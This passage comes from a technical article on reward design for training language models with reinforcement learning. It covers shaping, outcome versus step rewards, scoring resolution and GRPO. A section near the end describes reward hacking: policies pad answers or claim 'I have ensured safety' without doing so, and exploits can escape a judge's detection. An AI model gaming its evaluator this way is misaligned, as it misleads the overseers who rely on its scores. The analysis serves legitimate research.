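where the average runs over all the ways in which the reference model might complete the response. This is a kind of average of the final scores that gives extra weight to good completions. As β grows, it approaches the ordinary average, and as β shrinks, it approaches the best score that any completion could get. The proof rests on the fact that the trained model's probabilities for all possible completions sum to 1, which leaves only the ratio for the part already written.

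The result holds for any two language models, including a badly trained pair. It guarantees that the token scores fit the model's own score for the whole response, but experiments are needed to test whether that score is any good. Yuan and colleagues trained on about 33,000 maths prompts with eight solutions each and tested the reward model by having it pick the best of many solutions. It beat their reimplementation of a method that labels steps by sampling continuations. Collecting labels that way takes 38.8 times as much computation as training an ORM, and adding them to the training data brought no further gain. Zhang and colleagues cite *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui and others, 2025) as an example of using token-level rewards to train a policy rather than to choose between solutions.

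*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) calls scorers of this type "implicit PRMs" and includes FreePRM among them. If the terms are defined by training labels, Yuan and colleagues' model is an ORM that also produces step scores. Preference learning often involves a similar mixture. *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (2024) notes that the learned reward function is dense, while the feedback used to learn it comes only at the end of a trajectory.

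### Step rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Adding rewards along the way can change which behaviour earns the most. *Potential-based shaping* is a way to add them without this risk. Chan and colleagues take it from a theorem that Ng, Harada and Russell published in 1999. The developer picks a function Φ, the *potential*, which gives a number to every state (for a language model, the text so far). Moving from state s to state s′ then earns an extra reward of

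F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of the original one. Here γ is the discount factor, which sets how much less a later reward counts than an earlier one. It is often 1 for language models, and then F is simply the change in potential.

A natural potential is the estimated chance of success. Suppose a four-line solution is right, and the estimates go like this:

| | Start | Line 1 | Line 2 | Line 3 | Line 4 |
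|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of success | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Step reward | – | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The step rewards sum to 0.5, which is the outcome, 1, minus the starting estimate, 0.5. Each estimate in between is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. (In the formula, the potential after the end of the episode is 0, so the last line earns 1 for the right answer plus a shaping term of 0 − 0.8, which is the same 0.2.) A failed attempt with estimates of 0.5, 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0 would earn step rewards of 0.1, −0.3, −0.1 and −0.2, which sum to −0.5.

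Every attempt at the problem starts from the same 0.5, so each attempt's total is its original reward minus 0.5. Subtracting the same number from every attempt's reward can't change which policy has the highest average, so the best policy stays the best. The estimates don't have to be accurate for this to hold. If the 0.3 had been 0.9, the rewards for lines 2 and 3 would have changed to 0.3 and −0.1, and the total would still have been 0.5.

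The guarantee holds only if the potential depends on the state alone, so that a state counts for the same amount when the policy enters it as when it leaves. All endings must also have the same potential, normally 0. The developer must use the learner's discount factor and apply the formula at every step, including those where the potential falls. If a developer replaced the −0.3 with a 0 to avoid penalizing the model, the total would rise from 0.5 to 0.8. A policy could then earn reward by repeatedly getting into trouble and recovering, because each recovery would add reward that the setback before it had not subtracted.

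Most step bonuses don't cancel in this way. If the right answer earns 1 and every true line earns a bonus of 0.1, the sound pen solution earns 1.4, while twenty true but useless lines with no answer earn 2. Lightman and colleagues saw similar behavior while collecting labels, when some first-phase solutions got stuck in endless sequences of reasonable steps that made very slow progress. A bonus may be harmless in a particular task, for instance if it is constant and all attempts have the same length, but the developer has to check.

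A developer may also want to change the best policy, but shaping can't do that. If the original reward is the answer check, the flawed and the sound pen solutions both end with a total of 1 − 0.5, whatever the potential.

Shaping can speed up learning. Line 2 in the table has a reward of −0.3, but its return-to-go is −0.3 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.4, because this attempt recovered and succeeded. An algorithm that relies on the full return would strengthen line 2 here. If the estimates are accurate, 30% of attempts that reach this point succeed and give line 2 a return of 0.4, while 70% fail and give it −0.6. The average is 0.3 × 0.4 − 0.7 × 0.6 = −0.3, the same as the step reward. An algorithm that puts more weight on the immediate reward gets this −0.3 from a single attempt, without needing many attempts to average out the random variation in later lines. If the estimates are poor, the immediate reward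 can mislead the algorithm just as quickly.

Chan and colleagues argue that their attention-based rewards are potential-based shaping and so cannot change the objective. Their potential is the final score times the attention shares up to the current token. Neither quantity exists until the response is finished, so the potential is a function of the text so far only if that text determines the rest of the response. This holds when the policy always picks its most probable token. For policies that sample, they suggest averaging over possible endings.

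In practice, the shares sum to 1 for each response, so the β mixture leaves the total reward unchanged, but return-to-go depends on how the shares are distributed. Suppose the policy can end a solution with either of two lines, and the solution scores 1 either way. If the first line receives 20% of the attention and the second 60%, their returns are 0.2 and 0.6, so an algorithm that counts only rewards from the last line onwards would favour the second. The same applies to Grad2Reward, which uses return-to-go. Neither paper reports a test for this effect, so its size in practice is unclear.

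Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove a related result about whether to reward changes in expected success or its level. The *Q-value* of an action is the expected total reward if some fixed policy μ takes over afterwards. The *advantage* is how much the action raises that expected total. Using the advantages of any policy μ as step rewards leaves the best policy unchanged, whereas using Q-values can favour a policy that is worse by at least a third of the maximum reward.

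In one two-step task, the policy μ succeeds only 20% of the time after opening A, but a better second step would always succeed. After opening B, every second step succeeds 70% of the time. If the rewards are levels, meaning the success rate after each step, A followed by the better step totals 0.2 + 1 = 1.2 and B totals 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4, so training favors B. If the rewards are changes in the success rate, which starts at v, A followed by the better step totals (0.2 − v) + (1 − 0.2) = 1 − v and B totals 0.7 − v, so training favors A. The choice between levels and changes matters for methods that sample continuations from a step and use their success rate as its reward.

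### Does the total contain enough information?

Even if step rewards and a final total can share the same best policy, a learner may lose something by having only the total. Jia and colleagues study how much it loses in *offline* learning, where it has a fixed collection of past attempts and can't make new ones. Each attempt has H steps, and a true reward function r* assigns a reward to every state-action pair. The learner sees the reward for each step in process data, but only the sum of those rewards, R, in outcome data.

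To turn outcome data into process data, the learner first splits the attempts into two halves. On one half, it finds the candidate reward function whose step rewards, summed over each attempt, best fit the recorded totals by least squares. It then uses that function to fill in the missing step rewards on the other half, and runs any algorithm designed for process data on the result.

The main theorem limits the error this introduces. Write J(π) for the average total reward of a policy π under the true reward function, and Ĵ(π) for the same average under the fitted one. With N attempts and K candidate functions, with probability at least 1 − δ and up to a constant factor,

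|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ H^(3/2) × √( C × log(K/δ) / N )

C measures *coverage*. It is the largest ratio, across all state-action pairs, of how often π reaches a pair to how often the policy that collected the data reached it. If π reaches some pair in 20% of attempts and the data-collecting policy reached it in 2%, C is at least 10.

C compares how often the two policies take an action at a single step. Suppose an attempt has ten decisions between two options, the old policy chose at random, and the new one always picks the first option. If the state doesn't record earlier choices, the new policy picks the first option at each step twice as often as the old one, so C is 2. But it produces its full sequence of ten choices 1,024 times as often. Researchers had expected learning from totals to depend on this larger number, which grows exponentially with the number of decisions, rather than on C.

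Even with step rewards, the worst case requires an amount of data proportional to C. Having only totals therefore increases the data needed by at most a factor polynomial in H. That factor can still be large, since under this bound doubling the length of attempts requires eight times as much data for the same accuracy. The abstract of Jia and colleagues' paper in the proceedings of ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference, omits the qualification about polynomial factors that the earlier version includes.

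The proof has to deal with errors that cancel. A fitted reward function could be 0.3 too high at one step and 0.3 too low at a later one, and its totals would still be correct. A new policy might take the first step but not the second, and its total would then be 0.3 too high. The proof handles this with the *Markov property*, which means that what happens after a state doesn't depend on how the attempt got there. Suppose the data contain two routes into a state and two routes out of it. Either route in can be followed by either route out, so there are four possible totals. If the fitted function gets all four right, both routes in must have the same error, and both routes out must have the opposite error. The total will then also be right for a new policy that passes through this state, whichever of these routes it combines.

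States where the errors vary a lot must be rare in the data, or the variation would have shown up in the totals. By the definition of C, the new policy can visit these states at most C times as often as the data does. Jia and colleagues apply this argument layer by layer to avoid a penalty for the whole sequence at once.

The fitted step rewards may therefore be wrong even when the totals are right. In the simplest case, where the totals match exactly and each action leads to one definite next state, the error at every step is the change in some function of the state. This error has the form of a shaping term, so it doesn't affect which policy is best.

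The theorem assumes that the true reward function is among the candidates, that the collecting policy produced the attempts independently, and that the data cover whatever the new policy does. The Markov argument also helps less for language models. If the state is the entire text so far, each state can be reached by only one route, and Jia and colleagues acknowledge that step coverage then essentially becomes coverage of whole trajectories. The same is true for process data, so the comparison between the two kinds of data still holds, but learning from either could require an enormous amount of data.

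The theorem also doesn't cover replacing a reader with an answer check, because it defines "process" and "outcome" feedback as the same underlying reward delivered at different times, either in parts or as a sum. If that reward is the reader's mark for each line, the flawed pen solution totals 1 and the sound one totals 4. An outcome label in this sense distinguishes them, while the answer check gives both a 1.

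Jia and colleagues conclude that any gap seen in experiments between step labels and outcome labels probably comes from the limits of the algorithms. That would follow if the experiments had held the underlying reward fixed. But when people who read the working supply the step labels and an answer key supplies the outcome labels, the gap may instead come from what the labels measure. The theory in *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) also compares labels that measure different things. One learner gets a label for the correctness of each step, the other gets only the final answer, and both must learn to tell whether a chain of reasoning reaches the right answer.

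### When the learner has to explore

Most reinforcement learning for language models is *online*, meaning that the policy keeps producing new attempts as it trains. In this setting, the timing of reward alone can greatly change how many attempts the learner needs. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a task with only two steps, in which the learner knows exactly how actions lead to states. The reward is a weighted sum of d features, passed through a curve. About d²/ε² attempts are enough to get within ε of the best policy if the learner sees the reward for each step, but the number it needs is exponential in d if it sees only the total.

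Adding rewards together can remove information that a learner could use. In a hypothetical two-step task, the learner first enters a code of 20 binary digits and receives a reward equal to half the fraction of digits that are correct. The second step's reward brings the total to 0.5 if any digit is wrong and to 1 if the whole code is correct. A learner that sees both rewards can flip one digit at a time, check whether the first reward rises or falls, and work out the code in about 20 attempts. A learner that sees only the total gets 0.5 for every wrong code and may have to try about a million codes.

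Both learners have the same best policy and the same evaluator, so only the timing differs. But these step rewards contain information that the total lacks, and copying or spreading the 0.5 could not recover it. The example also fits the offline theorem. The totals would be enough to identify the right code if past attempts included it reasonably often, but if only one attempt in a million did, C would be a million.

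Chen and colleagues also give an online algorithm that learns from totals. The number of attempts it needs is proportional to H³/ε² and to *coverability*, which measures how hard it is for even the best possible set of data to cover everything the candidate policies might do. The guarantee needs rich enough sets of candidate functions for rewards and values. Every algorithm that sees only totals fails on the two-step task, so that task must have very high coverability or break one of the assumptions about candidate functions.

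The algorithm fits the reward function and the estimates of future reward together, favouring explanations of the data under which some untried behaviour would earn high reward. Chen and colleagues show that fitting the reward function first and exploring afterwards can fail completely. The fitted function may be wrong about behaviour the policy has never tried, and if the policy then never tries it, the data needed to correct the mistake is never collected. The offline method of filling in missing step rewards also fits the reward function first, and Jia and colleagues leave its extension to online learning for future work.

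## How finely the evaluator scores

In the code-guessing task, the early reward helped only because it was fine-grained enough, with 21 possible values, one for each number of correct digits. If it had been pass or fail for the whole code, every wrong code would have earned 0, and the learner might have needed a million attempts even if it saw both rewards. A single reward at the end would have worked as well as the early one if it had been the fraction of correct digits.

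A pass-or-fail score has a *scoring resolution* of two because it can take only two values. In one baseline of *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language-model judge marks each response from 1 to 10, which gives a resolution of ten. A similarity measure or a probability can take so many values that it is effectively continuous. These counts include every score an evaluator could give, even those it never uses. For example, a judge with a hundred-point scale might give only multiples of ten.

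Resolution is separate from the number of rewards or labels. In Lightman and colleagues' PRM800K, the 75,000 solutions average nearly eleven step labels each, but a label can only be positive, neutral or negative.

The resolution can change between the labeler and the final score. Lightman and colleagues' PRM learned from three-valued labels but predicted a continuous probability for each value. To score a solution, they had to count "neutral" as either positive or negative, and the choice made little difference. When they multiplied the step scores, the PRM's picks had the right answer on 78.2% of problems with neutral counted as positive and 77.4% with neutral counted as negative. When they used the lowest step score instead, the figures were 77.6% and 77.8%. Later, to label data for smaller models, they converted the probabilities to two values, calling a step incorrect if its chance of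 a negative label was above 20%, a threshold they describe as arbitrary.

### Resolution and reliability

A finer scale carries more information only if the evaluator uses it consistently. Suppose two solutions deserve 60 and 80 out of 100, and a judge's marks have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 20. The judge ranks the better solution higher about 76% of the time and lower the other 24%. Now suppose the judge uses a five-point scale, on which the solutions deserve 3 and 4. The judge gives the right mark 90% of the time and otherwise misses by one point, equally often in either direction. The better solution then ranks higher about 91% of the time, and nearly all the other cases are ties.

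Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had twelve graduate students and six language models rate the same 150 items, drawn from six benchmarks, on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The researchers measured agreement by intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters give identical marks. Unlike ordinary correlation, it falls if one rater is consistently more generous than another.

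| Scale | Reliability of the human panel | Reliability of the model panel | Agreement between the two panels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.957 | 0.944 | 0.853 |
| 0–10 | 0.941 | 0.950 | 0.805 |
| 0–100 | 0.953 | 0.947 | 0.840 |

Each panel was about equally reliable on every scale, but the panels agreed with each other best on 0–5 and worst on 0–10. The results also varied by task, with agreement highest on 0–100 for sentence similarity and on 0–10 for MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions.

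Raters could use fractions on all three scales, and 3.7 out of 5 is as fine a mark as 74 out of 100. The experiment therefore varied the scale's range more than the number of available values, so it can't show that six values are better than a hundred, only that changing the scale can change the judgement. After Li and colleagues converted all marks to a common range, each model's marks on the three scales agreed with one another at 0.949 on average for toxicity but only 0.740 for MT-Bench.

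Reliability can also vary a lot while resolution stays fixed. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) trains a small language model to follow instructions such as length limits and required keywords. Another model turns each prompt into a checklist, a verifier answers yes or no for each item, and the reward is the share of items with a yes. Three training runs used different verifiers but the same checklists, so the possible rewards were the same. Before training, the small model scored 73.89% on IFEval, a test of instruction following. After training with its own untrained version as the verifier, it scored 73.83%. It reached 82.41% after training with a 20-billion-parameter verifier and 84.00% with a 120-billion-parameter one.

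Some developers choose a coarser scale to make scores more reliable. *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes training an agent to write research reports, using a judge that originally gave each rubric item one of three marks. The developers found that strong models agreed less with each other, and with human experts, about "partially satisfied" than about the other marks. They therefore reduced the three marks to two and credit the change with clearer rewards and faster training.

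Merging marks removes some disagreements but makes others larger. If "partially satisfied" now counts as a failure, two judges who chose "partially" and "not satisfied" will agree, but two who chose "partially" and "fully" will differ by a whole point instead of half a point. The change therefore improves reliability only if most disagreements are between "partially" and "not satisfied".

### Levels per criterion and number of criteria

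A developer can also get a finer reward by adding criteria. Dash and colleagues give the example of a prompt that requires three bullet points, a mention of Paris and no use of the word "travel". A response that meets two of these requirements earns 2/3. Each requirement is judged as either met or not met, and the reward is the average of the three judgements, so it can be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

*ActReview* (2026), a paper on training models to write peer reviews, uses more levels for each requirement. Its judge scores each requirement as a whole number from 1 to 5, and the method rescales these scores to between 0 and 1 and combines them by weight. Three equally weighted requirements would allow 13 different totals, so anyone reporting a resolution needs to specify whether it applies to one requirement or to the combined reward.

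Averaging several judgements can also reduce noise. Dash and colleagues show that if the verifier's errors on K yes-or-no items are independent, the variance of the average is at most 1/(4K). Using four items instead of one therefore lowers the maximum variance from 0.25 to 0.0625. The benefit shrinks if the verifier tends to make the same mistake on all four. A single judgement on a five-value scale has as many possible values as the average of four yes-or-no items, but it lacks the averaging that reduces noise.

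### When "dense" means "graded"

Dash and colleagues call their checklist reward "denser" than pass or fail, although the policy still gets one reward per response. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) use "dense" the same way in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*. They trained language models to produce an exact film line about a box of chocolates and compared two rewards.

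The "sparse" reward is 0 if the line is missing from the output. If the line is there, the reward is 1 minus a penalty for extra text, with a minimum of 0.5. (So even this reward isn't strictly pass or fail.) The "dense" reward is

r = max(0, 1 − D/n)

where D is the *edit distance*, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that would turn the output into the target, and n is the length of the longer of the two. If the target were "cat", then "cut" would earn 1 − 1/3 = 0.67, while "dog" would earn 0.

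Clay and colleagues note that the edit-distance reward does not score each token separately. Both rewards come once, at the end, and depend on the same output and target. They differ mainly in resolution, although the criterion also changes slightly, from containing the line to resembling it. The table gives the share of outputs with the exact line before and after training.

| Model | Before training | After "sparse" reward | After "dense" reward |
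|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | over 98% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The graded score helped the two small models a lot, which rarely produced the line at first. Qwen2-7B produced it often enough to learn without one. Qwen3-8B never produced it, and neither reward helped. Clay and colleagues conclude that a dense and accurate reward can teach behaviour a model almost never shows, and the Qwen3-1.7B result supports this. But the Qwen3-8B result suggests grading isn't always enough when the starting rate is zero.

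The graded score also had a drawback. Clay and colleagues fine-tuned some models on the line before reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B ended with fewer exact matches under the edit-distance reward than under the "sparse" one. They suggest that edit distance gives too little extra reward for an exact match. The line has 68 characters, so one wrong letter lowers the reward by only about 0.015.

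Clay and colleagues ran a second comparison on a single competition maths problem, which the model initially solved 3.92% of the time. When the reward was a check of the final answer, the model improved to 10.2%. When a judge read the solution and gave partial credit for five milestones, the model reached 92.2%. They call this judge a process reward model, but it adds up the credit into one reward after the solution is finished. The judge also has access to the working, which the answer check doesn't, so the larger improvement may not come from the finer score.

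Partial credit can also rise without any correct answers. In this comparison, a solution with the wrong answer can earn at most 0.6, either by completing all five milestones or by answering 118, a known near miss for the correct answer, 117. Clay and colleagues first trained one version of the model away from the correct answer. Under the graded reward, its average score then rose to about 0.6, but it never solved the problem.

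### How often pass or fail produces a tie

A common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples a group of attempts at the same task and compares each reward with the group's average. It makes above-average attempts more likely and below-average ones less likely. If all the rewards are equal, they provide no direction for changing the policy.

Suppose each attempt passes independently with probability p. Then all G attempts get the same pass-or-fail reward with probability

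p^G + (1 − p)^G

where the first term is the chance that they all pass and the second the chance that they all fail. With eight attempts, this is about 85% for p = 0.02, 0.8% for p = 0.5 and 43% for p = 0.9. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, compares a pass-or-fail reward to two flat plateaus with a cliff between them. A policy that nearly always fails spends most of its attempts on the lower plateau.

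This helps explain why the two Qwen models could respond so differently to pass-or-fail scoring. At Qwen3-1.7B's starting rate of 0.48%, 96% of groups of eight would contain no exact match. At Qwen2-7B's rate of 3.52%, 75% would contain none, so one group in four would have an exact match to reinforce. Under the edit-distance reward, even two wrong outputs usually get different scores.

A developer can also reduce ties by sampling more attempts. With p = 0.02, going from 8 attempts to 64 lowers the chance of a tie from 85% to 27%, but each group takes eight times as much compute. Once a policy passes about half the time, ties are too rare to matter much. *What Broke & Why* therefore recommends pass-or-fail scoring for tasks that have only those two outcomes, provided that the policy already succeeds sometimes.

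Breaking a tie helps only if the difference in scores reflects a difference in quality. GRPO usually divides each attempt's difference from the average by the group's standard deviation. Suppose seven attempts score 0.70 and one scores 0.71. After the division, the higher one has a weight of 2.65, the same as a single success among seven failures. If the extra 0.01 is noise from the judge, the algorithm reinforces a random attempt as strongly as it would a real success. Without the division, that attempt would have a hundredth of the weight of a real success.

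### How a pass mark can change the goal

A developer can turn graded scores into pass or fail by choosing a pass mark, but this can change which policy is best. Suppose policy A always scores 0.6, while policy B scores 1 or 0 with equal chance. A has the higher average, 0.6 to 0.5. With a pass mark of 0.7, A never passes and B passes half the time, so training favours B. With a pass mark of 0.5, A always passes, so training favours A again. Raising the pass mark can therefore shift training from rewarding safe policies to rewarding risky ones.

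Graded scores can also distort the goal if the developer wants a full pass. Dash and colleagues define strict success as meeting every item on the checklist, and call the difference between strict success and partial credit the *relaxation gap*. Suppose one policy always meets two of three requirements, and another meets all three 60% of the time and none otherwise. Under partial credit, the first scores 0.67 and the second averages 0.6, so training favours the first even though it never completes the task.

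One remedy is to reduce the reward for incomplete work. In a later version of their method, Dash and colleagues give full success a reward of 1 and multiply partial credit by a factor β. If β is 0.5, the policy that always meets two of the three requirements earns 0.33, while the one that sometimes meets all three still earns 0.6.

Lowering the resolution doesn't have to change the goal. Instead of using a pass mark, the developer can round at random, so that a score of 0.6 becomes a pass with 60% probability and a fail with 40%. Policy A then passes 60% of the time and policy B 50%, the same as their average scores. This works for every policy, because an attempt with score s has an average rounded reward of

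s × 1 + (1 − s) × 0 = s.

Random rounding adds variance of s(1 − s) to the reward for that attempt. For example, if a policy's scores average 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1, their variance is 0.01, while the rounded rewards have a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so estimating the average equally precisely would take 24 times as many attempts. Rounding preserves the goal only for algorithms that use the average reward directly. Dividing by a group's standard deviation, as GRPO usually does, can change how much weight each task gets.

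### Comparing the two rewards with the same grader

*Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) defines two rewards from one verifier, a language model that outputs 1 if the last line of a response is correct and 0 if it isn't. The binary reward is the sampled output, and the soft reward is based on the verifier's probability for that output. If the verifier outputs 1 with probability 0.7, the soft reward is 0.7 and the binary reward is 1 in 70% of samples. If the verifier puts all its probability on 0 and 1, the binary reward is the soft reward randomly rounded to 0 or 1, so the two have the same average but the binary reward is noisier.

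The 0.7 also measures something different from Clay and colleagues' edit distance. It is the verifier's confidence that the answer is right, whereas an edit-distance score of 0.7 means the output is partly right. Two completely correct answers can therefore get different soft rewards if the verifier's confidence in them differs.

*Knowing When to Ask* (2026) compares binary and partial-credit rewards for a language model with 3 billion parameters that learns when to call tools. The researchers reran the same training, changing only the final reward. The binary reward required the answer to match the answer key exactly, while the graded reward used *F1*, which measures the word overlap between the answer and the key. If the key is "Barack Obama" and the model answers "President Barack Obama", exact match gives 0. Two of the model's three words are in the key and both of the key's words are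 in the answer, so F1 is 0.8.

They then tested both models by exact match on 500 questions from each of five benchmarks. The averages were nearly the same, at 48.2 for the model trained on F1, the graded reward, and 48.0 for the one trained on exact match. The F1-trained model scored higher on two benchmarks that require combining facts, HotpotQA (41.6 to 40.4) and MuSiQue (22.9 to 21.1), so it must have scored about two points lower in total across the other three.

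Clay and colleagues' small models gained far more from graded rewards, but they started with almost no successes. The tool-using model ended up getting nearly half of the questions exactly right under either reward. The tie formula doesn't apply directly to this model, because its training method uses a learned estimate of expected reward instead of comparing groups. But at that success rate, a policy can already learn plenty from pass-or-fail rewards. Different tasks and models could also explain part of the difference.

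### Are fine scores easier to exploit?

One argument for pass-or-fail scoring is that a policy can exploit a graded score more easily when the grader is a flawed learned model. If slightly more flattering answers score slightly higher, the policy can learn to exploit a flaw in small steps. With a pass mark, those steps do not raise the score until an answer passes, and an answer that already passes cannot score higher.

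*What Broke & Why* warns that a policy can raise its continuous score without getting better at the task. In one example, developers trained a search agent with F1 as the only reward. Scores now varied enough within each group, but the agent began to make excessive tool calls and training collapsed. The guide attributes this to a reward that did not measure whether the agent had evidence for its answer or the resources its searches used. An exact-match reward would not have measured these either, so the example is better evidence that the reward lacked a criterion than that fine-grained scores are dangerous. The guide still favours continuous scores when they measure the goal itself, such as how much of an object a predicted outline covers.

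Pass-or-fail scoring also doesn't fix the grader's flaws. Shan and Shao describe policies that pad their answers to seem complete or write "I have ensured safety" without doing anything to ensure it. A judge fooled by these tricks can pass an answer as easily as give it a high mark, and a pass earns full credit. When Dash and colleagues used yes-or-no judgements and made the policy its own verifier without safeguards, its IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% over 400 training steps. They attribute the drop to the verifier approving almost everything.

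*Binarization Flattens the Score Space* (Cole, 2026) argues that coarse scores can also make exploitation harder to detect. It treats each verdict as the result of comparing a hidden score with a cutoff. Suppose the cutoff for a pass is 0.7, and training changes the policy so that every score ends up 1.5 times as far from the cutoff as before. A 0.8 becomes 0.85 and a 0.45 becomes 0.325, but no verdict changes. If the judge also gives half credit for scores from 0.4 up to 0.7, the second answer drops from half credit to none, and the change becomes visible.

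Cole tested this with one judge that scored outputs for maths and science problems on seven criteria. Cole stretched the scores for each criterion in each subject, making 14 cases. The changes were visible in all 14 cases with three grades, but in none with pass or fail. With 1,024 outputs and full knowledge of the score distributions before and after the change, a statistical test detected a 1.5-fold stretch at least 96.5% of the time. Cole recommends keeping at least three grades, whereas the Step-DeepResearch developers did the opposite.

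The two recommendations rest on different assumptions. Cole's proof assumes that hidden scores follow a bell curve and that the cutoffs stay fixed. Step-DeepResearch merged its grades because judges disagreed about where the middle grade belonged. Cole's data also showed the cutoffs moving more than sampling noise would explain, and Cole advises developers to monitor this movement.

A developer can't detect every exploit even with a continuous score. If a confident style raises the marks on all seven criteria in the same proportions as real improvement would, the policy appears from the judge's scores to have improved. Cole constructed two such policies with identical patterns of grades and a predicted difference of 18.25 percentage points in true accuracy. Four searches through candidate outputs found no exact natural example, but Cole still advises checking gains against outside evidence,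 such as correct answers withheld from training. Cole did not train separate policies on pass-or-fail and three-grade rewards, so these results concern what a developer could detect, not whether a policy would exploit the judge less if trained on pass-or-fail rewards.

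## Whether the three properties can vary independently

Experiments on feedback often change two properties at once. For instance, the judge that Clay and colleagues used on the competition problem both read the working and gave partial credit. Perhaps the properties can't be separated, or the experimenters had no reason to separate them. One way to find out is to try to build every combination.

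Take two evaluators (the answer check and the reader who goes through each line), two timings (one reward at the end or one per line) and two scales (binary or graded). To compare the eight resulting schemes, we need a second attempt at the pen problem beside the flawed one. This attempt gets the discount right but slips on the subtraction:

1. 12 × 2 = 24.
2. 25% of 24 is 6.
3. 24 − 6 = 16.
4. The answer is 16.

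The graded answer check subtracts 0.1 for each dollar between the answer and 18. The graded reader gives the fraction of lines so far that come before the first mistake. When the answer check gives four rewards, it repeats the same result at every line.

| Evaluator | Rewards | Scale | Flawed solution (answer 18) | Subtraction slip (answer 16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer check | One at the end | Binary | 1 | 0 |
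| Answer check | One at the end | Graded | 1 | 0.8 |
| Answer check | One per line | Binary | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Answer check | One per line | Graded | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 |
| Reader | One at the end | Binary | 0 | 0 |
| Reader | One at the end | Graded | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Reader | One per line | Binary | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| Reader | One per line | Graded | 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.25 | 1, 1, 0.67, 0.5 |

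All eight schemes are possible, so setting one property doesn't determine the others. The evaluator matters most in this example. The answer check always scores the flawed solution higher, while the reader scores the other one higher, or gives both a 0 when there is only a single binary score.

Two schemes with the same timing and the same scale can also give opposite labels. For the flawed solution, the binary answer check gives 1, 1, 1, 1 and the binary reader gives 1, 0, 0, 0, so they disagree on every line after the first. Uesato and colleagues trained their ORM on the first kind of label and their PRM on the second. *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines outcome supervision differently, as a score for the final result and 0 for every other token, which would be 0, 0, 0, 1 here.

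This freedom has some limits. An evaluator that applies a fixed rule can't give more distinct scores than it has distinct observations. For a yes-or-no question, an answer check can give at most two scores, even on a hundred-point scale. Scoring during an attempt also limits the evaluator's information. In Uesato and colleagues' PRM-RL, the reward model picks each line before the next one exists, so its choice can't depend on the final answer.

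### Is an outcome reward a special case of a process reward?

*Scaling of Search and Learning* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) surveys methods that might reproduce OpenAI's reasoning model o1. It states that an outcome reward "can be seen as a special case of the process reward", with the rewards for intermediate steps set to zero.

This is right about timing, because the list 0, 0, 0, 1 has a value for every step and an algorithm that accepts step rewards will accept it. It is not right about information. The reader labels the flawed solution 1, 0, 0, 0. Setting the intermediate labels to zero gives 0, 0, 0, 0, whereas the answer check gives 0, 0, 0, 1. The reader's last label is still a judgement of the working, so getting the outcome reward also requires a different evaluator.

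Zeng and colleagues illustrate process and outcome rewards with a solution whose second-to-last line contains an error that makes the final answer wrong. The process labels are 1, 1, 1, 0, 0. Setting all but the last to zero leaves a final reward of 0, the same as an answer check would give. The two final rewards would differ only if a mistake left the answer correct, a case that the same section of the survey describes as a weakness of outcome rewards.

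The answer check can't do everything a reader can, because it can't tell the flawed solution from a sound one that also ends in 18. One could defend the claim only in part, by pointing out that a reader can ignore the working and score only the answer, as the check does.

Sullivan and Koller (2025) make a similar claim in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*. They call an ORM a "trivial" PRM that treats the whole attempt as a single step, because they define a PRM as any function that cuts an attempt into parts and attaches a number to each part. The number doesn't have to be a judgement of that part, so an answer check repeated at every line would also count as a PRM.

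### One score or ten labels

A better argument against counting timing and resolution separately is that step-by-step labels and a single final score can give the same information. Suppose a reader labels the steps of a ten-step solution up to the first error. The error can come at any of the ten steps or not at all, so there are 11 possible patterns. If the reader instead gives one score at the end, the number of correct steps before the first error, that score runs from 0 to 10 and also has 11 possible values. Anyone who has either the labels or the score can work out the other.

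But the learning algorithm uses them differently. Say the first error is at step 7. If the labels become rewards, steps 1 to 6 earn 1 each, and the return-to-go falls from 6 at step 1 to 1 at step 6 and 0 from step 7 onwards. If the only reward is a final 6, the return-to-go is 6 at every step, so an algorithm that weights steps by return-to-go would strengthen the mistake at step 7 as much as the correct first step on this attempt.

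With the basic policy-gradient formula, the two updates are equal on average. The final score of 6 credits step 7 with the six correct steps before it. Step 7 had no influence on those steps, so the extra credit averages out over many attempts. The single score therefore leads to the same best policy, but with noisier updates.

A developer could write a program that turns the 6 back into six 1s and four 0s. That would restore the lower weight on step 7, but only because the program attaches a separate reward to each step, which changes the timing. Reward timing depends on the form in which rewards reach the algorithm.

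The algorithm can also find differences between steps when it receives only final rewards. Imagine a group of four attempts at the pen problem, all of which start with "12 × 2 = 24":

- Two continue with "25% of 24 is 8". One ends in 18 and the other in 16.
- Two continue with "25% of 24 is 6", and both end in 18.

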